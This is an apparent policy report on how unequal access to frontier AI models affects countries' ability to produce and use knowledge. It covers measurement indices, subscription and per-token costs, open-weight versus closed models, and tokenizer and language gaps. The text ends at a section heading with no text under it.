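# Unequal access to frontier AI models and countries' capacity to produce and use knowledge

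## What epistemic capacity is, and how access to AI could change it

Countries differ in their access to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company may sell a model in one country but not in another. A subscription that a Norwegian ministry can easily afford may be a significant expense for one in Malawi. The models work better in English than in Tigrinya, and for most governments the computers that run them are abroad. People already use these models to search scientific literature, write software and draft policy papers, so unequal access could widen the gaps between countries in science, public administration and policy analysis. But if a cheap model can supply expertise that a country lacks, unequal access could matter less than expected, and the gaps could even narrow.

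National epistemic capacity is a country's ability to produce knowledge, check it and use it in decisions. A university laboratory that studies drug-resistant malaria produces knowledge when it sequences parasites from local clinics. Another group checks the result by repeating the analysis, and the health ministry uses it to decide which drug to buy. A tax office produces knowledge about the country's own economy, such as which firms exist, what they earn and whose returns look wrong. It audits the firms it flagged to check whether they had underpaid, and uses the results to decide where to send its inspectors next year. A finance ministry's analysis unit that estimates who would lose from a fuel subsidy cut needs a household survey, a colleague who can find mistakes in the calculation, and a minister who sees the estimate before settling the budget.

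A country can do well at one of these activities and badly at another. For example, the malaria laboratory may publish in the best journals while the ministry keeps buying the old drug.

### What existing indices measure

No standard index covers all of this, though several cover parts of it. The main index for official statistics is the World Bank's *Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI)*, which rates how well, how broadly and how often a country's statistical system collects, produces and publishes good data. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of five pillars, which are data use, services, products, sources and infrastructure. The World Bank's *New Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI) data release* (2025) covers 188 economies. Richer countries tend to score higher, but Burkina Faso and Senegal score much higher than their incomes would predict. For 2019, the World Bank's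 *Measuring the Statistical Performance of Countries* reports an average score of 86.4 for the top fifth of countries and 37.5 for the bottom fifth.

The pillar for data use is the closest to epistemic capacity, but it covers only one of the five groups of users that the World Bank meant to score. The Bank planned to include the national legislature, the executive, civil society, academia and international organisations. According to its *Technical Documentation of SPI Indicators*, it dropped all but the international organisations for "lack of established methodology". The remaining indicators measure, for example, whether a country's poverty estimates are comparable over time and whether its child mortality data meet United Nations standards. A country could therefore earn full marks for data use even if no member of its parliament used statistics. The 2025 release did not change the method.

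Older measures of scientific capacity include research spending, researchers per million inhabitants, and counts of papers, citations and patents. These mainly track inputs and production. Citations come closest to showing whether findings are correct and used, but scientists also cite mistaken papers, and a study of malaria in one country can gather hundreds of citations abroad without changing what any clinic in that country prescribes.

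Political scientists have tried to measure the capacity of the state itself. In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues built an index of "information capacity" for 85 states, going back to 1789. It is based on whether a state runs a reliable census, publishes statistical yearbooks, keeps civil and population registers, and has a statistical agency. The index doesn't measure how officials use the information these institutions collect. Hanson and Sigman's broader index combines a state's power to tax, coerce and administer, but a government can be strong in all three while doing very little analysis. Both series end in 2015, according to the QoG Institute in Gothenburg, which distributes the information index and the *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, so they can only describe where countries stood before the current generation of AI.

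Measures of epistemic capacity repeatedly leave out the use of knowledge, probably because use is a matter of behaviour and so is hard to count. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, explains use with a model from psychology in which officials act on evidence only if they have the capability (knowledge and skills), the motivation and the opportunity to do so. An AI model can plausibly add to officials' capability, but it is less clear how it would increase their motivation to consult the evidence.

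### Models, weights and APIs

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers through training. They feed the model enormous amounts of text, code and images and adjust the weights until it predicts the next piece of text well, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Training takes thousands of specialised chips and very large sums of money, most of which the developer spends before it has any customers. Running the finished model, called inference, costs far less per question, but the cost recurs with every use and is higher for long, complicated tasks. Both training and inference need chips and data centres, which are usually called "compute". A country that cannot train a leading model may still be able to run one.

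A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic released Mythos only to selected organisations because it is good at finding security flaws.

Most users reach a frontier model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. They need an internet connection and a way to pay, but no chips of their own. The developer keeps the weights, decides when to change the model and can cut off access. Open-weight models, such as those in the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, have published weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt them, and the developer cannot take them back. This suits a tax office, for example, because taxpayers' files never have to leave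 the building. Outsiders can modify such a model but cannot rebuild it without the training data, so open weights alone do not make a model fully open. Its developer also has almost no way to stop misuse.

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In a wider count of notable models released in 2025, American institutions produced 59, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Nearly all other countries use models developed elsewhere, though France and the United Arab Emirates are among the partial exceptions.

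### From technology to outcomes

The same panel of scientists describes AI's effects as the result of a five-step chain: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and outcomes. The panel was describing economic outcomes, but the chain applies equally well to knowledge, and a tax office can serve as an example.

Technology sets the limit of what is possible. If no model can read handwritten ledgers in Amharic, no office can automate that job. Access determines who could use the capability, and it depends on infrastructure, cloud services and APIs. The panel stresses that access yields nothing by itself. If the tax office buys a licence, its audits will not change until it cleans up its taxpayer records, trains inspectors, changes how it selects tax returns and settles who answers for a wrongly accused firm. That work is adoption, where the panel sees most of the obstacles: high initial costs,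 uncertain returns on the investment, difficulty finding a worthwhile use, and staff who resist the change.

Diffusion is the spread of use from the place that adopted first to everywhere else, for example from the large-taxpayer unit in the capital to the provincial offices and the customs service. It is uneven because the later offices have less money and fewer skilled people. National outcomes, in this case more revenue or fewer pointless audits, appear only after diffusion.

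A health programme in India shows how the benefits of AI can depend on a country's capacity to act on its results. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people there for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands of patients because a care network already existed to treat the people it identified. In a district without eye surgeons, the same software would have identified patients who could not get the surgery they needed locally.

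The chain's arrows run only one way, which is a weakness because using AI also changes the people who use it. The United Nations panel says elsewhere in its report that capacity is partly a result of AI, through its effects on skill and overreliance. It describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. In mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring version reduced this harm. Schoolchildren are not analysts, but the result suggests how a ministry could produce more reports each year and become worse at telling whether they are right.

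### Availability, quality and quantity

Access is also more than a yes-or-no matter. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways in which it can be unequal. They write about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They mainly discuss people and organisations, but say that similar dynamics extend to competition between states.

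Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. An agent is formally available if someone offers it, the law allows it and the infrastructure exists. It is practically available if the person can afford it, knows how to use it and can do so in their own language. A licence to use a model does not guarantee a working agent, because the agent also needs software that gives it tools and keeps it on task. So far, a few providers control most of the good versions of this software.

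An agent's quality covers how well it reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which tools and databases it can use, and how it tends to behave. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality. Cheap models may catch up in reasoning while the databases that make an agent useful remain restricted. A finance ministry's analysis unit, for example, could well have a capable model but no household survey data to give it.

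Quantity is how many agents one can run. A laboratory with a large budget can have hundreds of agents try different approaches to a problem at once, while a poorer one tries one approach at a time. Research that the paper cites found that extra agents improve performance on complex tasks, especially the harder ones. The gains shrink when the agents are all alike, and a varied group of modest agents can sometimes outperform one superior agent. A country can therefore partly make up for lower quality by running more agents, but only if it can pay for the compute.

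Sharp and colleagues add that those with the fewest alternatives are likely to depend most on the agent, and so to suffer most when it fails or the provider interrupts the service. A ministry with two economists would find it harder to go a week without its model than a ministry with twenty.

How much unequal access harms users depends on whether they are competing with each other. The malaria laboratory loses little when a laboratory abroad gets a better model, and may benefit from its discoveries. The tax office is worse off as soon as the multinational companies it audits have better agents than it does, even if its own agents have not changed. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites some early evidence that less capable agents predictably lose when they negotiate with more capable ones. The paper leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequalities,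 such as the difference between having a good lawyer and a bad one.

### Spreading expertise or rewarding it

One of two expectations among people who study these questions is that AI will spread expertise to those who lack it. Poorer countries are short of specialists, and a model can give specialist advice at any hour to anyone who can describe a problem in ordinary words. Several studies inside firms found that AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff, narrowing the gap with experts. Studies in Kenya found better outcomes when health workers had an AI system to support clinical decisions. The price of running a model of a given ability has been falling, and ChatGPT use grew quickly in low- and middle-income countries, far beyond that of earlier AI tools that required more technical skill. If a "good enough" model meets most of a ministry's needs, it may matter little that someone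 else has the best one.

The other expectation is that AI will most benefit those who already have what they need to use it well. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said, "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist." A tax office with twenty years of clean digital records can use an AI system on them at once, while an office with paper files has to digitize them first. Advantages may also compound, since better services attract more users, whose data then improve the services further.

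AI may narrow differences in skill within a task and still widen differences between countries, and the panel suspects that it does both. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 government analysts. In the richer country, all of them use AI, but each gets only 10% more done because they are already skilled. In the poorer country, each user gets 30% more done, but only 100 analysts use it. Output rises by 10% in the richer country and by 3% in the poorer one, even though AI helps each user in the poorer country three times as much. The relative gap starts to close only once more than a third of the poorer country's analysts use AI.

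So the disagreement is about whether a model replaces scarce skills and institutions or needs them to work. An agent that runs a whole workflow might let a ministry do without the specialists it cannot hire. But the studies that found the levelling effect looked at people using AI as a tool, and Sharp and colleagues doubt that the effect would carry over to systems that do the work with little human input. Most research on AI's economic effects also comes from rich countries, large firms and work in English, where the records, training and managers were in place before AI was introduced.

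## What the best models cost, and how well cheaper ones replace them

An individual may buy a monthly subscription to an AI app, while an office that connects a model to its own software pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes. Both also need a phone or computer and an internet connection, which are the only costs for someone who uses a free app.

### Subscriptions and phones

In 2024, annual output per person was about $86,000 in the United States, $2,700 in India and just over $1,000 in Nigeria. A subscription at $20 a month, or $240 a year, would equal 0.3% of that output in the United States, 9% in India and almost a quarter in Nigeria. Researchers and civil servants usually earn more than the average, so the subscription would take a smaller share of their income, but the contrast between countries remains. A Nigerian ministry that bought the plan for 50 analysts would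 spend about as much each year as eleven average Nigerians produce.

Companies sometimes charge less in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, for 399 rupees a month (under $5), and that November it began giving new subscribers there a free year. At full price, the plan costs about 2% of India's output per person. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its website and app for free, and kept them free in August 2026 when it raised prices for software developers, according to a report in the Chinese business press, *DeepSeek不再白菜价？* (Liu, 2026). An official can use a free app to summarise a report, but a tax office can't use one to process its database every night.

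The phone is harder to discount. In Nigeria, a $200 phone costs nearly a fifth of a year's output per person. Very small models can at least work without an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline from a model on their phone. They still need the phone, and a model that small does only one narrow job.

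### Paying by the token

When other software uses a model, the model's developer charges by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The same sentence takes more tokens in some other languages, so it costs more. Developers also charge more for the output a model writes than for the input it reads. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

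These sums are small for simple jobs. A million tokens is about 1,500 pages, so using Astra to read a 150-page report and write a two-page summary would cost about 85 cents, and using Sol would cost about 21 cents.

Agents cost far more because they take many steps to finish a task, and the user pays for the text they read and write at every step. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' ranking and has the same token prices as Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the average test task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes at the model's highest effort setting. At that rate, an agent costs about $36 an hour, or $870 a day if it runs nonstop, which is as much as three and a half years of the $20-a-month subscription.

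At $36 an hour, an agent running at full power may be cheap for an American agency compared with the salary of the specialist it helps or replaces. Over a 160-hour month, however, it costs about $5,800, far more than ministries in most poor countries pay an economist, so an office that can't afford to hire an expert may find the agent even more expensive.

Few offices need to run an agent this way, though. Users can set how much effort most leading models spend on a problem, which changes both the price and the result. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored 58 at maximum effort for $10.04 a task and 35 at low effort for $0.98.

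### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

The price of any given level of quality has fallen fast. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that its quality-adjusted price index for language models dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. "Quality-adjusted" means that the index accounts for how good the models are as well as what they cost. Suppose a company sells a model that scores 50 on a set of tests for $10 per million tokens. A year later, it sells a model that scores 70 for the same $10, and a competitor sells one that scores 50 for $2. The company's price hasn't changed, but a model that scores 50 now costs $2 instead of $10, and a quality-adjusted index records that fall. The OECD measures quality with a weighted average of common benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, and uses the per-token prices that developers pay for cloud access.

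Competition probably explains part of the decline. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best performance available for the price has risen from two to eight in three years, and that a model usually stays among the best for its price for only a few months.

American output per person is about 32 times India's, so an 80% fall in prices is not enough to offset the difference in income. Relative to average income in its country, an Indian laboratory now pays more than six times as much for the same amount of AI as an American laboratory did before prices fell.

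The index also measures the price of tokens rather than what users pay for a finished task. The OECD warns that agents use so many more tokens per task that the real cost of using AI may rise even as each token gets cheaper. In October, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most expensive of the leading models that Artificial Analysis compared, at $13.04 a task. Fable 5.2, released the next month, costs twice as much per task. It wrote 275 million tokens during the tests, against a median of 73 million for comparable models.

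But the cost of matching an older model keeps dropping. GPT-6.2 Sol does about as well overall as GPT-6 Astra, which ranked second in October, for about 15% of the cost per task. Always using the best model costs more with each release, but buyers can save a lot by accepting the performance that was best a month or two ago.

### The frontier premium and four possible worlds

How much a country loses by not using the best AI systems depends on the gap between them and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call this gap the "frontier premium". *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) describes four scenarios, based on whether the premium is high or low and whether progress at the frontier is fast or slow.

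The Carnegie researchers call fast progress with a large premium "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy. It protects its methods and blocks distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and a reason to restrict the best models, as it did briefly in June 2026. Money alone would not buy access. The researchers suggest that a country find something in the AI supply chain that the United States needs and use it as leverage. That may work for the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Countries that supply nothing so hard to replace would depend on the goodwill of others.

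The other scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". The name "Tiered Access" fits a world of slow progress and a large premium. A country without a frontier model would have worse tools than the leaders, but it would have years to bargain for better ones, perhaps jointly with its neighbours. Its staff could also learn to use a system before it went out of date.

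If progress is fast and the premium for the best models is small, powerful systems reach everyone within months. Access then matters less than how quickly institutions can change, and "Transform or Die" is a fair description of that situation. For example, a tax office that takes three years to approve new software is in trouble even if the software is free.

When progress is slow and the premium is small, a country does best by putting cheap models to good use before others do, and has the least reason to build its own. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend something close to this to middle powers, by which they mean countries with some global influence but no leading AI company. They argue that such countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The advice assumes that these countries can keep buying frontier models,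 which is in doubt in Chokepoint World.

### How large the premium is

Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. The table shows index scores and average costs per task from October and November 2026, at the highest effort setting unless otherwise noted.

| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
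| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 57 | about $0.95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 46 | $2.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | Closed | 35 | $0.98 |

GPT-6.2 Sol's cost is 15% of GPT-6 Astra's. The cost for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and is for the previous edition of the index, so it is only roughly comparable.

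The best cheap substitute for a frontier model is currently another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol scores 8 points below Fable 5.2, while the best open-weight model scores 19 below, and Sol appears to cost less per task than the open-weight Kimi. Even at low effort, Opus 5.5 scored higher than any model whose weights were public in late October, the best of which scored 32. (Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November.) A country that wants good work for little money would therefore buy from OpenAI and remain dependent on a foreign company. If it wants a model that nobody can take away, the best open-weight option scores about 11 points lower than Sol.

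Researchers also measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The comparison includes only closed models on public sale, so it leaves out any stronger ones that companies keep to themselves. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in its latest overall estimate, from May 2026.

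Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in visual and spatial reasoning. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The October edition of the Intelligence Index, the first to take most of its weight from private material, fits this explanation. The gap between the best closed model and Kimi was 3 points on the old edition and 12 on the new one.

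The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. On the scale that Raschka used, the top score among closed models rose by roughly 14 points from June to September and by roughly 31 from September to December. A model three months behind in December therefore trailed by about twice as many points as one three months behind in September.

### Open-weight models are not always cheap

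DeepSeek became known for its low prices. In April 2026 it released V4-Pro and V4-Flash with open weights, at about a seventh of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. The US government's AI evaluation centre judged V4 to be about eight months behind the leading American models. In August DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's prices. At busy times, a million tokens of output now costs 27 yuan (about $4), up from 6 yuan, and repeated input costs twelve times as much as before. The new prices are half as high at other times.

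DeepSeek says it charges more at busy times to allocate its resources more sensibly, and it encourages customers to move their work to quieter hours. The busy times follow the Beijing working day. The second busy period runs from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Nairobi, while an office in Brazil could do a full day's work at the lower rate. One Chinese developer complained to Liu's newspaper that DeepSeek now costs as much as similar models.

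Moonshot's models have followed the same pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The earlier Kimi K3 cost more to run on office tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

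Open weights limit how much a developer can charge, because customers can turn to another company that hosts the same model or run it themselves. But running a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is expensive. In September, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

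Staff also add to the cost. Mozilla surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that open models reached working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, cited by 27% of developers, while 17% said the models were not good enough. The published regional breakdown omits Africa, where hardware and support are probably harder to get than in the regions it covers.

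Many African developers still choose open-weight models, and getting the top score is not their main concern. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, gives the example of Sunflower, a multilingual model from Uganda. Its developers built it on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, then used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train, but they can run on a phone and need less computing power. Developers can also train them on speech, which helps people who read little.

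### Which work needs the best model

The premium differs so much between tasks that a single country can be in two of Carnegie's scenarios at once. It is largest in science. One benchmark in the Intelligence Index tests agents on 70 computer-based scientific research tasks, and a task counts as completed only if the result passes every check. GPT-6 Astra completed 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, while most open-weight models failed more than 90%. On research-level physics problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 72% and Kimi 45%. The malaria laboratory could use a cheap model to tidy its references or draft a grant report, but it would lose a lot by using one to run a whole genetic analysis.

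For some computer work, the best performance costs nothing extra. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model on a test of technical tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

The test closest to the work of the finance ministry's analysts is probably AA-Briefcase, where models turn large collections of files into spreadsheets and presentations. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 1574 points and Kimi K3 came second with 1543. These are Elo ratings, which come from comparing pairs of results. By the usual formula, a 31-point lead means the better model wins about 54% of the time, a difference an office would hardly notice. On a different test of professional work, Mozilla reports a 92-point lead for Fable 5, which means it wins about 63% of comparisons. The same report shows a much larger gap in finding several facts in a very long text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%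 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. An auditor searching years of procurement files therefore has good reason to pay for the better model.

ORF Middle East argues that open-weight models only need to be good enough for most business tasks, that Chinese ones already are, and that buyers then choose on cost. Developers' behaviour partly supports this. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. But popularity shows only that buyers found the models worth their price. A ministry deciding who loses a disability pension cannot tolerate mistakes that would be acceptable in sorting a company's customer emails.

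Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also think that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks. They built a benchmark for the fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including biology, chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law, and deliberately left out government. Leaving it out is reasonable for work like processing forms, but governments also defend networks, regulate banks and argue cases in court. In some of this work, as in tax audits, they face opponents who may have a better model.

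Whether an open model can replace a closed one also depends on the length of the job. Mozilla found that both kinds could handle jobs that take a person less than about eight hours and that neither was reliable beyond twelve hours, so the choice of model mattered only for jobs in between. That range has moved upwards as newer models manage longer jobs, and many ordinary requests in a ministry take a person much less than eight hours.

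Some work is still too hard for every model. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, concluded "not yet". Users who pay for the best model also still have to check its answers. On factual questions that it could not answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. Catching those errors takes someone who knows the subject, and the countries that most need a model's expertise have the fewest such people.

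## How well models work in the world's languages

An official who works in Odia or Amharic may pay more than a colleague who works in English, because the same request takes more tokens, and may still get a worse answer.

### Why a model is weaker in some languages

A model learns a language from text, and most languages have little text online. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* that nearly half of all web content is in English, the first language of only about 5% of people. Other major languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, have roughly a tenth as much. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have almost none and are called "low-resource" for that reason. Much of what a model learns in English carries over to other languages, but a model trained on very little Chichewa text will make mistakes in the language and lack information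 that has been written down only in Chichewa.

Developers also have few tests that can show when a model does badly in a particular language. MMMLU, a widely used multilingual test, has the same multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects in 14 languages. Apart from Arabic, the only African languages among them are Swahili and Yoruba. A developer that relied on this test would not notice if a new model were worse at Tigrinya.

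The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model reads it, adds a separate problem. Its designers build its vocabulary from a large sample of text. They start with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merge the pieces that most often occur together, until the vocabulary has perhaps 200,000 entries. Common English words become one token each, while words from languages that are rare in the sample are split into several tokens.

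Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The extreme case was Shan, a language of Myanmar. GPT-4's tokenizer used one token for the English word "you" and nine for a Shan equivalent, which consists of a consonant and three marks. They also found that even Portuguese, the closest language to English by this measure, took about 50% more tokens than English.

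### One sentence in English and Telugu

OpenAI's release announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), gives token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages. The greeting took 24 tokens in English and 45 in Telugu, a language of southern India. With the previous tokenizer, it took 27 in English and 159 in Telugu.

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) gives simple formulas for the effects of such a difference. If a text has *r* times as many tokens in another language as in English, it costs *r* times as much to process, and 1/*r* as much of it fits into the context window, the fixed number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. For the Telugu greeting, *r* is 45/24, or about 1.9. At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, sending the greeting a million times costs $60 in English and $112.50 in Telugu. A window of 128,000 tokens holds 5,333 copies in English and 2,844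 in Telugu. With the old tokenizer, it would have held only 805 Telugu copies. Answers also take longer, because the model generates them one token at a time.

Longer texts show the same improvement for Telugu, but not for every language. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in about 2,000 professionally translated sentences. The table shows each language's token count as a multiple of the English count. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

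| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Bengali | 5.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Telugu | 8.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 1.8 |

OpenAI's larger tokenizer vocabulary cut the number of tokens needed for Hindi text by about two-thirds but did not reduce the number for Santali, which has its own script. Sarvam's figures show that Odia and Santali need so many tokens because of the choice of vocabulary rather than the languages themselves.

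The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of language. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a helpline chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month would cost about $600 on GPT-4o in English and $3,000 in Odia. The Odia version would cost about $54 on Sarvam 105B, partly because Sarvam charges much less per token. The researchers did not compare the quality of the answers, which a state government would need to do before switching.

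*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that Amharic takes 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokenizer. Somide treats this as the difference in cost, but an Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English, so the extra cost of a whole document is probably lower. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 needs only about a third as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same Amharic text. For Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, *M-GATE* (2026) found that token counts differed roughly sixfold between providers' tokenizers. Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, but an office can get token counts from them for a sample of its own documents before it buys.

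A better tokenizer lowers the price of using a model but doesn't necessarily improve its answers. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) found that speakers of many languages paid more for OpenAI's models and got poorer results, which suggested that the two problems go together. Somide compared token counts with GPT-4o's test scores in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation, though 15 languages are too few to rule out a link. Wolof needs few extra tokens, but the model averaged only 37% in it. It averaged 59% in Amharic, the most expensive of the 15, and 74% in Swahili. Somide argues that accuracy depends mainly on how much text in the language the model was trained on.

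### Is the gap closing?

The gap with English has narrowed greatly for languages with many users and plenty of text. On a test of reasoning and knowledge in OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80% in English and 6% in Amharic, while GPT-4o mini scored 94% and 43%. But in Northern Sotho, a South African language, the score rose only from 27% to 37%, a smaller gain than in English.

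By 2026, scores on MMMLU were similar across languages. Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A* lists scores for the company's own model of 90% to 93% in 12 of the 14 languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian, with 90% in Swahili and 84% in Yoruba. Interfaze is advertising its product, but GPT-5 also had similar scores in Japanese and English. It scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on a harder version of the English test from which MMMLU was translated.

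Models look much worse on tests that require them to write. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) describes a test in which models translate a text into other languages and back. The best open-weight models scored above 88 points with high-resource languages and below 50 with low-resource ones, a level the paper calls unusable. It also found that the usual multilingual benchmarks poorly predict which models people prefer, whereas its own test predicted this almost perfectly. Picking the right answer out of four is easier than writing a correct letter, so the high MMMLU scores probably overstate the models' ability.

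Models also do worse in languages outside the common tests. *Left Behind* (2026) examined 2,000 responses and found that models scored 14 to 17 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The only model in the study designed to cover many languages performed worst, and it sometimes answered in a related but wrong language.

Scarce text may matter less for reading. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) tested models' understanding of the same articles in 18 languages. The average gap between English and 16 of the others was 0.077 on their scale, but the gap between Portuguese, which has plenty of text, and those 16 was only 0.016. Most of the loss apparently came from moving from English to any other language. A model may therefore serve a ministry tolerably well for reading reports in a less common language, but not for writing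 to citizens in it.

### Does language reduce the number of users?

Misra and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tried to measure how much language holds back the use of AI in 147 economies. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, mainly by how much text each language had in a large collection from the web. Then they used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from the CIA's *World Factbook*, and gave the country that language's label. Any country whose dominant language was not in the high- or mid-resource group counted as low-resource.

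In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in the low-resource countries used AI, compared with 21.3% in the others. But the low-resource countries are also poorer, so the researchers controlled for output per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population. They gave most weight to the comparison countries that resembled the low-resource ones. This shrank the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1, so language accounts for less than a fifth of the raw difference.

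The study's headline figure of about 20% is those 2.1 points divided by the 10% of people who use AI in the low-resource countries. Compared with the estimated 12.1% who would use it if language were no obstacle, the shortfall is 17%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38%, and two of the four statistical methods the researchers tried gave intervals that just included zero. After weighting, the comparison rests on the equivalent of only about 21 countries. For 2024 the estimated gap was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could not tell whether the gap was growing.

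A regression across countries can't show that language caused the shortfall, because the low-resource countries may differ from the others in ways the controls miss. For example, Afghanistan, Ethiopia and Myanmar are all in the low-resource group and have all had recent wars. The controls also leave out literacy, schooling and digital skills. Low levels of any of these could reduce AI use, and could also be more common in countries whose languages have little text online.

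The labels are doubtful too. Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language there, though many of their people don't speak it. Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also official, counts as low-resource. Mistakes like these make the two groups look more alike, so they could hide part of a real effect. Misra and colleagues found similar or larger gaps when they classified countries by other rules. Language probably reduces use, but 20% is a rough guess at how much.

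### Japan's sudden growth

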